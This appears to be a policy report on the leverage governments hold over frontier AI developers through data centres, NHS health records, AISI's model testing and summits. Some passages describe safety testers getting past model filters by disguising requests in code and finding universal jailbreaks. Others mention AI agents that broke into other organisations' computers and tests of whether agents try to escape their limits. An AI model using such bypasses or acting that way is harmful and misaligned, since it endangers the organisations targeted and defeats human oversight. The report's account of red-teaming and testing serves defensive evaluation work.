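A host government usually wants a share of a data centre's income rather than its closure. Before building, the owner needs to expect a return on the full $10 billion cost. Once the site is built, the owner will keep it running as long as the chips earn more there than they would elsewhere, even if the owner never recovers the $2 billion spent on everything except the chips.

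Phillips-Robins and colleagues put a large technology company's cost of capital at about 6 per cent. At that rate, recovering $2 billion over twenty years takes about $174 million a year. The host could take nearly all of that through a new tax or a higher electricity price before the owner would gain by leaving, and the cost of moving the chips would let the host take a little more. The host's gain is real but small next to a $10 billion investment. Vernon's theory predicts larger gains from a mine because much more of the spending is trapped.

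The calculation assumes that the owner expected to earn no more than its cost of capital. The host government could take more if computing power were scarce and the site very profitable, unless the owner could earn the same profits elsewhere.

### What protects the owner

Every few years, the owner has to decide where to put its next chips. It may prefer its existing site, which has a building and a grid connection, but if it has an empty, powered hall in another country, it could send the new chips there. A host government that had just raised taxes would have to persuade the owner to spend another $8 billion in its country.

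The host could not easily get those chips from someone else. Akimitsu found that one company does nearly 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. If a host seized a shipment, Washington could also refuse an export licence for the next one. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says the sites planned in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could be among America's consequential strategic assets, so the US government would probably not treat a seizure as a private commercial dispute.

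Many host governments would have to deal with an American owner as well as an American chip supplier. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, found that American companies operate a disproportionate share of them by investment value, particularly those for AI. It advises governments to consider how much money and political capital they would spend on a dispute over jurisdiction.

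Local users can also make a data centre harder to close, much as they make a ban on a model harder to carry out. Britain's Data Centre Covenant adds to this effect by rewarding sites that provide secure computing for the NHS.

An owner can also choose partners the government would not want to alienate, as Kennecott did. France is building its planned campus with Nvidia, which makes the chips the site will need when the first ones wear out. Putting pressure on the campus could therefore damage France's relationship with its most important supplier.

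### Contracts and investment treaties

Contracts can fix electricity prices and tax terms for years. India has gone further and offered foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. A government that makes such a promise gives up much of what, under Vernon's theory, it could later take.

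Investment treaties typically let a foreign company bring a claim before an international tribunal if the host government seizes its property or treats it unfairly. Eden and colleagues think these treaties give companies more protection and bargaining power. But according to Eden, Vernon thought by 1998 that the treaties promised little and were easy to breach.

Spain's experience with renewable energy gives both views some support. After investors had built solar and wind farms, Spain cut the payments it had promised them, and foreign owners brought dozens of treaty claims. Tribunals awarded many of them compensation, but Spain has mostly resisted paying. A treaty can therefore make it costly for a government to break a promise, even if the owner isn't paid quickly.

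Many American data-centre owners lack even that protection. The United States has no investment treaty with Britain, France or Germany that lets companies take the host government to arbitration, and the agreement that replaced NAFTA ended such claims between the United States and Canada after a transition period. An American company might gain some protection by owning the site through a subsidiary in another country. Otherwise it would rely on its contracts, the host country's courts and pressure from Washington.

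### When hosts have changed the terms

Sweden raised the electricity tax on data centres that were already running. It had cut the tax to almost nothing in 2017 to attract investment, but withdrew this relief in July 2023 for both existing and new sites. Less than a year later, Microsoft announced that it would spend 33.7 billion kronor on cloud and AI infrastructure in Sweden, its largest investment there. Losing the tax break evidently did not drive Microsoft away, perhaps because Sweden's low-carbon electricity mattered more to it. The Swedish government did not ask for anything concerning AI models when it withdrew the relief.

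Foreign-owned power stations offer a less encouraging precedent. They resemble the mines Vernon described, because the owner can't easily move a power station and often has only one possible customer, the national grid. *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux* reports that private investment in electricity generation in developing countries grew dramatically in the 1990s and then collapsed. Fear that host governments would rewrite contracts may have kept investors away, but the financial crises of the late 1990s also discouraged them, so the collapse is ambiguous evidence for the theory.

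Politicians can avoid most disputes with existing owners by restricting new sites instead. In April 2026 Maine's lower house passed a bill to pause the construction of large data centres until November 2027, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). Such a pause gives a state no leverage over sites already running, and may help their owners by limiting competition.

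### Why tax is easier to obtain than safety

Vernon's theory does predict that a government can get somewhat better tax and energy terms once a data centre is built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its life, compared with $338 million for losing typical state tax incentives and $221 million for a 50 per cent rise in electricity costs. If moving abroad also left an owner without a working site for a year, the owner would lose less by accepting either change than by leaving.

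Taxes and electricity charges also fall on the company that owns the trapped assets. The host government can impose them by law and collect them without the owner's cooperation, and it can apply them to the whole industry, as Sweden did.

Safety terms are different because many of them require something from the developer, which may only be a tenant. Suppose Britain told the owner of an operating $10 billion site to exclude any developer that refused testing by AISI, and the next-best tenant would pay $50 million a year less. The owner would probably obey, since it would still be better off staying. But the developer could move its work to another country, just as it could before the site was built.

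A long rental contract would not necessarily tie the developer to one site, because a large cloud company could serve it from another of its data centres. Being excluded from the site would hurt the developer most when a shortage left no room elsewhere.

Physical security is the main exception, because the host can require it directly from the owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest that a country or group of countries with even a few per cent of the world's AI computing power could do real harm if it could credibly take that capacity offline. Such a shutdown could put pressure on developers as well as owners, but it would also harm the host's own users.

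Waiting until a data centre opens is therefore a poor way to get a testing agreement. Ministers who have missed their first chance could still attach conditions to benefits that they renew. For example, if Britain offered its electricity discount for four years at a time, it could add a testing condition to the next offer without breaking a promise. That offer would come when the owner was deciding where to put its new chips.

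## Are health records worth enough to developers to bargain with?

A government can also grant access to medical records for a few years at a time, provided it never hands over a copy. Britain's records are unusually complete, and in December 2025 its health innovation minister, Zubir Ahmed, said the country should make money from them, according to MediFormatica.

### What the NHS holds and who controls it

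Nearly everyone in Britain has a general practitioner (GP), whose practice keeps a record of their illnesses, prescriptions and test results. Hospitals keep separate records of scans, operations and emergency visits. A patient in England keeps the same NHS number for life, so researchers can link these records. EY's 2019 consultancy report *Realising the value of health care data* counted about 55 million GP records, 23 million records of specialist care and 100,000 sequenced genomes.

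The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government service for researchers, began collecting GP records in 1987 and now holds them for more than 71 million people, including many who have died or moved away. According to MHRA's *Global impact of UK health data resource highlighted in newly published paper*, over 80 per cent of recent studies using the service linked GP records to hospital, death or other data. The drug industry's British trade body, the ABPI, says in *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026) that NHS records represent the whole population, whereas American researchers often have to work from insurance claims, which show what an insurer paid for and may stop when a patient changes jobs.

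But the records are scattered among thousands of organisations. Melanie Ivarsson, who runs the government's new Health Data Research Service (HDRS), told peers in June 2026 that she had heard of researchers having one or even two children while they waited for data (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Innovation in the NHS*, 2026).

A minister can't simply give a developer these records. About 6,000 GP practices are each the "data controller" for their own patients' records, which makes them legally responsible for how anyone uses them. Hospital trusts control their own records, and NHS England controls several national datasets. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical data on half a million volunteers, is an independent charity. Patients can also opt out of research, and Ivarsson said 3 to 5 per cent had. Parliament could move control of GP records to the HDRS, as some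 witnesses proposed to the committee, but the service was still studying the question in June.

### What would a buyer pay?

The best-known valuation is EY's figure of £9.6 billion a year for NHS records. It combines up to £5 billion in value to the NHS with about £4.6 billion in benefits to patients, such as faster diagnosis and better-targeted treatment. EY assumed that the NHS had already cleaned and linked its records, and said that the cost of doing so needed further research. EY was estimating what Britain could gain by using its own data well, so the figure is little help in working out what OpenAI or Google would pay.

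EY separately estimated the market value at "several billion pounds" in total rather than per year. It divided what investors had paid for companies with medical data by the number of records. Ordinary records came out at more than £100 each, and records combined with genomes at £1,000 to £5,000. At £100 each, 55 million GP records would be worth £5.5 billion. But the prices in those deals covered more than data. When the drug company Roche bought Flatiron for the equivalent of $950 per record, for example, it also got a software platform for cancer doctors. EY also warned that each extra record adds less once a researcher has enough of them, and that similar data from other countries would lower the price. Pamela Spence, who helped write the report, told BNN Bloomberg (2019) that the value was in the analysis rather than "in the data itself".

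Later estimates have the same problem. SCI (2025), an industry body, published research by the consultancy LEK that predicted over £10 billion a year of economic growth if drug companies had better access to British health data. Boston Consulting Group's figure of £10 billion to £15 billion a year, reported by Medical Device Network, combines revenue from data with savings in running costs. The UK government's *Value of Public Sector Data Estimate* (2025) gives £15 billion to £200 billion, but this covers all public-sector data and measures the benefit of making access free or cheaper. It acknowledges that there is no agreed way to value data.

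According to its *Prices and packages*, Barts Health, an NHS hospital group in London, charges researchers at least £3,500 in the first year for one user, plus cloud computing costs and a negotiated payment for the value of the data. The payment for the data could be much larger for a big company, but a frontier developer could easily afford the access charge. Any leverage therefore has to come from the NHS's power to refuse permission.

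Britain would lose little by refusing a developer access to NHS records, because universities, drug companies and the NHS's own analysts could still use them. A threat to refuse access is therefore easier to believe than a threat to block a popular model, but it would worry only a developer that needs the data.

### What a developer would do with the records

A drug company can use linked records to find patients for a trial, see who doesn't respond to a medicine, and watch for side effects after it goes on sale. A device company may need thousands of labelled scans before its product works. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, have already trained their models on a great deal of medical material from textbooks, journals and websites.

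Training on health records could make a model better at predicting illness or advising doctors, because the records would add information about what happened to real patients, such as which early symptoms turned out to be cancer or how people with three illnesses fared on a particular drug. But healthcare is only one of many markets for these companies, and much of what they sell there doesn't require training on patient records. Health Data Management reports that Anthropic's head of health, Syed Mohiuddin, thinks AI can already help with administration, while acting on a patient's behalf will require fuller records and stronger validation. But a hospital could supply one patient's record when the model needs it, without letting the developer train on everyone's.

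Alphabet may want health records more than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because it also owns the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. A government might have more leverage over a developer with such a business, but the best customers for the records would still be ordinary drug companies, which do not train frontier models.

Developers could also look elsewhere for health data. The merger that created the American data company IQVIA combined records on about 530 million patients, according to EY. *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides* (Deans, 2026) describes a project announced in November to make images from different American hospitals usable together. The same month, the US agency that runs Medicare published a non-binding plan to make health data easier for developers to use, according to the National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical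 Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026).

Israel's largest health organisation, Clalit, has long-running digital records for about half the country's population. Denmark can link its national registers through a personal number that it introduced in 1968. Both populations are far smaller than England's, which matters most for rare diseases. Synthetic records, which a computer generates to resemble real ones, are useful for testing software and carry less privacy risk. They are poorly suited to discovering an unknown link between a drug and a disease, because they can reproduce only patterns already in the data or assumptions used to generate them.

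Ivarsson said that many small companies had given up on British data and often bought access abroad instead. If a small biotech firm can buy access abroad, a frontier developer can too. The NHS's data are hard to match for research that follows a whole population over a lifetime, but no frontier developer appears to depend on them.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, signed an agreement with Google that gave DeepMind about 1.6 million partial patient records. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind used the records to test an app, later called Streams, that warned doctors about sudden kidney damage. The public learned of the arrangement only in February 2016, about three months after the trust shared the records, according to Infosecurity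 Magazine's *ICO Raps NHS Trust over Protection Failure in Google Trial*.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not adequately told patients how it would use their data. The ICO asked the trust to sign a formal undertaking (*Royal Free*, 2017). Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* lists four requirements: the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the work, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effect on privacy, and pay for an audit. All four applied to the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was the data controller.

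The audit concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at that time was lawful. Google later took over DeepMind's health team and in 2021 announced that it would retire the app. A damages claim on behalf of the patients failed, and the Court of Appeal upheld that result in 2024. The hospital had traded access to patient records for a useful tool, which was a modest investment term. Even if it had thought to ask for a safety term, one hospital would have had little bargaining power against Google.

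### Foresight

Foresight was a much larger project, and no company received the data. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records from about 57 million people in England, after NHS England removed names and other identifying details. Foresight learned to predict the next event in a medical history, such as a diagnosis or a hospital stay, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a sentence. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* says such predictions could show where early treatment would save lives.

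The researchers built Foresight on Llama 2, a model that Meta lets others download. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that Meta gained no access to patient data. It also reported that experts think records without names can still contain enough detail to identify someone. The project needed a frontier developer's model, and Meta had released it without needing any NHS records.

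NHS England paused Foresight, an AI project using GP data, after GPs objected. It had collected the data for research on Covid-19, and a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that the data would train an AI model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). RCGP (2025) announced in June that the committee had called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England presents Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which would connect the project to the data's original purpose, but its *Foresight AI case study* page still listed the work as paused in July 2026. The campaign group medConfidential adds in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the project's own draft paper contains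 no evidence that the model succeeded.

If doctors' representatives could halt a university project that ran entirely on the NHS's own systems, a developer in San Francisco would have good reason to doubt that a minister could deliver the same records to it.

### Reading the records without taking them away

Foresight ran in a "secure data environment", a computer system where approved researchers can analyse records but cannot download them. A company applies to use particular data for a stated purpose, and NHS England releases nothing until both sides have signed an agreement. The company's analysts then log in and work on records in which codes have replaced names. Staff check any result the analysts want to take out, such as a chart or table, to make sure it does not reveal anything about an individual.

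The HDRS is meant to turn this scattered system into a single service for the whole UK. It has up to £600 million in funding, including £100 million from the research charity Wellcome, and should cover its own costs by about 2030. According to the UK government's *Healthcare innovator appointed to Health Data Research Service* (2026), it was due to start operating in December 2026. In June it had nine staff.

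Ivarsson told the Lords committee that companies would be able to train AI on health data only inside "air-locked" environments. The data could not leave, the service would audit everything that happened there, and staff would review any output before release. The service's commercial terms were still undecided. As a government-owned company, it must charge enough to cover its costs and follow the rules on subsidies and procurement, which may limit its ability to offer cooperative developers a discount. Baroness Blackwood, its chair, said it was also considering a claim to intellectual property.

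Such a system lets the state stop access when an agreement ends or a company breaks its terms, which it could not do if it had sent out a copy. A model trained on the data poses a similar problem to a copy, because the company keeps much of the data's benefit after access ends.

A state can lose much of its leverage if a developer is able to keep a model trained on the state's health records. Suppose, as an invented example, that access to the records is worth $20 million a year to a developer, which sees a 30 per cent chance of losing it if it refuses a safety term. If the developer can take nothing away and has no substitute, its expected loss from refusing is $6 million a year. If it has already removed a trained model that does 80 per cent of the job, its expected loss falls to $1.2 million. The state keeps some leverage because the model will slowly go out of date as treatments change.

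The state can avoid this by keeping the trained model inside as well. That arrangement gives the NHS the most control, but it lowers the price a frontier developer would pay for access, because the developer would have to bring a valuable model into somebody else's system and could not use the improved version in its main products. Training also takes a lot of computing power. Nesta, in an analysis for Wellcome, recommends putting enough of it next to the data, but in June the HDRS was still discussing with the government what it might get.

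### The European Health Data Space

The EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space will create a similar system. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available for approved purposes, including scientific research and the training of AI. A company will apply to a national body for a permit, work in a secure environment and take out only anonymous results. Patients will have a right to opt out. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) gives the same date for the detailed rules on the network that will connect national systems.

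This will give developers a legal route to data from a population several times larger than Britain's, and so a better substitute for NHS records. It will also leave EU governments with less to bargain with, because the national bodies must grant a permit to any applicant that meets the regulation's conditions. Those conditions do not include testing a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities. A French minister could not add that requirement for one developer, and EU lawmakers could add it for all developers only by amending the regulation.

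### Patients can withdraw

A government that used health records to bargain with an AI company could make them less valuable just by announcing the deal, because patients might opt out. Two earlier attempts to collect English GP records for wider use collapsed because patients and doctors did not trust them. The NHS abandoned care.data in 2016 and shelved a second plan in 2021 after more than a million people had opted out. If another 5 per cent of the 57 million patients opted out, the records would lose nearly 3 million people. Those people would not be a random sample, so the remaining data would be worse for every researcher.

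Ivarsson said most patients accept commercial use if it serves the public and some of the value returns to the health service. A promise to test whether models can help people make biological weapons would serve the public, but it would not shorten waiting lists, and ministers might find it harder to explain than a new cancer drug.

Palantir, an American software company, has caused alarm in Britain even though it may use NHS data only on the NHS's instructions. It leads a £330 million project to connect NHS data systems. In 2026 NHS England widened some outside contractors' access to patient information despite an internal note warning of a "risk of loss of public confidence", according to City AM's *NHS gives Palantir wider access to patient data amid growing backlash*. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, defended the contract by saying that ending it could put at risk the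 company's plan to invest £1.5 billion in Britain. A government with leverage would instead use the contract to ask for more. Ministers will have a chance to do so in March 2027, when, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the first three-year term ends.

### Has anyone asked for safety terms?

The conditions in all these cases protect patients' privacy and data security, and none concerns the safety of frontier models. Nobody at the Lords hearing raised such a condition, though peers repeatedly asked how Britain would get its money's worth.

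The NHS does not appear to have given OpenAI, Anthropic or Google a large collection of records in 2025 or 2026, so it has had no obvious deal to attach conditions to. The closest agreements are for software, where the NHS has leverage as a buyer without trading away records. NHS England has arranged for staff to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which Microsoft expects to help with letters, rotas and discharge paperwork. A leaked memo from March 2026 describes plans to give NHS organisations access to large language models through the system that Palantir supplies, according to Digital Health's *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026).

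After the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, the NHS could reasonably refuse to run any agent near patient records until AISI had tested whether the agent would try to escape its limits or copy data out. This safety term would closely fit the purpose of a secure data environment, and GPs and patients would have reason to support it because it protects them. But it would cover only the models that developers wanted to bring in, so a developer with no interest in NHS work could ignore it.

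## What influence does testing expertise give a government?

Britain could ask for that test because it employs people who can carry it out. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It cannot fine a developer or stop a release, so it has influence only when developers want its help or worry about what it might publish.

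### How AISI works

In June 2023 the department had one AI researcher, according to an early progress report by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had more than 30 technical researchers within a year and more than 100 by late 2025. It attracted them while paying less than private companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, judging by WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which puts the American equivalent's budget at $10 million, about an eighth as much. The latest Budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

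AISI tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade human control. For cyberattacks, its staff give models problems graded by the experience a person would need to solve them. They also build simulated company networks and see how far a model can get into them on its own. To test safeguards, they look for a "universal jailbreak", a way of asking that gets a model to answer almost any dangerous question in a subject such as biology. AISI runs many of these tests on Inspect, software it wrote and gives away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect too, including some in the United States.

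Developers give AISI access to their closed models under voluntary agreements, usually in the weeks before a release. They sometimes include a version without its normal safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when safeguards block every dangerous question.

The developer alone decides whether to release the model. When AISI began, it said that it was not a regulator and would not declare any model safe. It chooses which results to publish, but it normally shows them to the developer first and leaves out details that would help an attacker. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five models identified only by colour. The government has not published the testing agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how far a developer can object to publication.

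### Why a developer would agree

Britain's AI Security Institute knows things that a company can't easily learn. To judge whether a model gives useful help with making a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments classify much of that knowledge. A company can hire biologists, but it cannot read intelligence reports on what terrorists have tried. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director of the institute, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

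Testing also helps a developer find flaws before customers or criminals do. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cost its developer $200 million, and AISI would find half of such flaws. AISI's test would be worth $10 million to the developer, or $8 million after subtracting $2 million of staff time spent cooperating. AISI could ask for a little more in return, such as permission to publish its results, but the developer would refuse to delay a release if that cost it $50 million. If a private tester could find 80 per cent of the same flaws, AISI's work would add only $2 million, which would just cover the staff time.

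An outside tester's assessment also has some value, because customers have reason to distrust a company's claims about its own product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. But AISI refuses to call any model safe, which limits what a developer can do with its results. It also had incidents of its own during testing in July 2026, which gave developers a reason to ask how safely it would handle an unreleased model.

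A threat to stop testing would worry few developers, since the government would lose its early access to the model. AISI could more credibly threaten to publish a serious flaw, or to tell the public that a company had refused access. It can make that decision itself, and it can repeat the threat with every new model. But if it published too readily, companies might stop giving it access to their models.

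### Flaws that developers fixed

OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025 is one of the clearest cases in which testing changed a product. From May, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and in GPT-5. OpenAI supplied versions with some protections removed and explained how the safeguards worked. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI then changed its software, retrained the filters that detect dangerous requests and adjusted how it enforced its rules. Testing began before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, though some of the fixes may have come after the launches.

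Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart several versions of the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the scores the filters gave each message. The testers got past the filters by disguising dangerous requests, for example in code. They also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign the filters rather than patch a single gap.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that cooperation worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, say AISI's pre-release tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities. That count doesn't measure how many were fixed or how serious they were.

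AISI's measurements suggest that safeguards have improved a great deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. AISI probably contributed to the improvement, but developers were also working on their safeguards with their own staff and other testers.

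All these changes were cheap for the developers. Retraining a filter costs far less than retraining a model, and it doesn't have to delay a launch. There appears to be no public case of a developer cancelling a release because AISI objected.

### Findings that changed no release

AISI's cyber tests have done more to inform governments than to change products. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from less than 9 per cent in 2023. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called the *Trends Report* the most robust public evidence from a government body on how fast frontier AI was advancing. AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months.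 By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

In April 2026 AISI tested an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

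Anthropic had already chosen to limit Mythos to selected users, including AISI, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. AISI's test therefore did not cause the restriction, but ministers used the result to warn British companies. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders on 15 April that skills once limited to a few expert criminals were becoming available through AI. They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was much better at cyberattacks than any earlier model. Companies that responded by fixing their software would be safer from attacks using any such model, whoever built it.

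AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download and run them. A British minister promised in February 2025 that it would examine models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). In July 2026 British and American testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The developer of such a model has little chance to act on the findings, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But a critical assessment could still persuade companies and governments not to use the model, which would matter to a developer that wanted them as customers.

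### The access dispute of autumn 2026

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI published a letter the same month that confirmed part of the problem. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Andy Burnham about this in the Commons.

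On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so his statement does not show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days.

How much access AISI had lost is less clear. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. Politico had described a narrower request to two companies, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Google had announced Argon on 30 September with access for a restricted group, so some customers may have been using it before AISI finished its tests. Findings at that stage can improve the safeguards for a wider release but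 come too late to protect the first users.

AISI's expertise did not protect it from the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic risked much more by annoying the White House than by disappointing AISI, which had no legal power. The letter on Mythos 5.1 made Anthropic's refusal public, which may have embarrassed the company. Narayan, however, credited conversations with the US government and described a long relationship built on trust. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology should not assume any arrangement will last.

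### AISI's letter to Andy Burnham

AISI also has influence through the ministers it advises. On 29 November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They called this conclusion highly uncertain. But according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

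The business magazine Inc. Russia reported more of AISI's evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher managed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI acknowledged that many of these figures were the developers' own estimates, so it relied on the companies for evidence as well as for access to their models.

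The directors also described how companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Even with better access before release, AISI could learn about the most important models very late if a voluntary agreement covers only those about to go on sale. AISI planned to propose voluntary industry standards on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. A developer could follow these standards without giving AISI anything to test, but outsiders could measure the developer against them.

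Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he spoke about it to a parliamentary committee. He had discussed the risks with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, two days earlier. Few technical bodies can get their concerns to those people so quickly. Amodei announced on the 30th that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, WSOC-TV reported. There is no evidence that AISI or Burnham caused the delay, and Anthropic might well have decided on it anyway.

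### Would legal powers help?

Critics argue that a tester can't press developers hard if it depends on their goodwill. If AISI asked a company to postpone a launch, the company could refuse and deny AISI access to its next model. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should not need developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a UK Parliament committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

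The government has another reason to keep developers happy. In the speech announcing that testing had resumed, Narayan said ministers would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. A government that wants the newest models for this work has more to lose from a dispute with the companies that make them.

When an MP argued that voluntary commitments were insufficient, a minister replied that regulations already covered AI where people use it and that a 2026 Act had given the government powers over unregulated chatbots. Neither the regulations nor the Act gives AISI a right to examine an unreleased model. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned to make developers' testing commitments legally binding, but the government has not introduced a bill.

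The argument against compulsion is that AISI could lose the help that makes its tests useful. The work on ChatGPT Agent and the Claude filters depended on this help. A law can require a company to provide a model, but it is much harder to require engineers to explain a filter's weak points or spend a week helping a tester attack it. A company facing possible penalties would probably let its lawyers decide what to share, and it might stop sending early versions that it was not obliged to provide.

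This is a weak argument against having a law, though it does justify wording one carefully. Companies would still want to find flaws before criminals did, and a legal minimum would not stop them from offering more. Parliament could give a separate regulator the power to demand a model, as MPs have proposed, and leave AISI's staff to work with the developers. Companies might still be more guarded with AISI if its findings could lead to a penalty.

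A British law would also have helped only partly in September. It could have required a test before Anthropic sold Mythos 5.1 in Britain, but it could not have forced the company to hand over a model it was keeping in the United States.

### Brussels and Ottawa

The EU AI Office has had a legal right to examine models since August 2026, and it may appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the White House asked a developer to withhold a model from the AI Office, the developer could comply only by breaking EU law or ending sales of the model in Europe. AISI has no such right and could only object if a developer withheld a model from it.

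The AI Office's power is strongest once a model is on the European market. AISI's main advantage is that it often sees a model earlier, when flaws are easier to fix. In spring 2026 the Commission was still discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic, weeks after AISI had published its results. The Commission had no power to enforce a request then, so the gap may narrow. It also had less testing experience than AISI, and in 2025 it put about €9 million of technical work on dangerous capabilities out to tender.

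A developer can comply with a legal demand and still make testing difficult. For example, it could give the AI Office access through the same interface its customers use, with every safeguard switched on, and answer questions slowly. The Commission could insist on deeper access, but its staff would need enough expertise to know what was missing.

With its present budget, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has little to offer a developer that AISI or a private tester doesn't already provide. The federal government created it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's budget. It also lacks the EU's legal power. Canada has excellent AI scientists, so it could probably build a stronger testing team if it paid for one.

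Working with the AI Security Institute (AISI) would be cheaper for Canada. In May 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on methods and share research findings, and in November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. If several governments accepted the results of a single test, a developer could satisfy all of them at once, and refusing would displease all of them. Canada would have to make sure the developer allowed AISI to share the results.

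## What have summits and joint declarations obtained from developers?

A government without a strong testing institute can still invite developers to a summit. The host can offer a chief executive publicity and a seat beside heads of government. Signing a safety pledge there may help a company look responsible to customers, legislators and the researchers it wants to hire. The host can embarrass a company that stays away, because journalists will ask why its name is missing.

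Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release.

A host government can easily invite a developer to its summit, and it alone decides whom to invite. But it would struggle to threaten a leading developer with exclusion, because a summit on frontier AI looks much less important without the companies that build it. The developer can also attend a summit hosted by another government.

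### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024 and obtained the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

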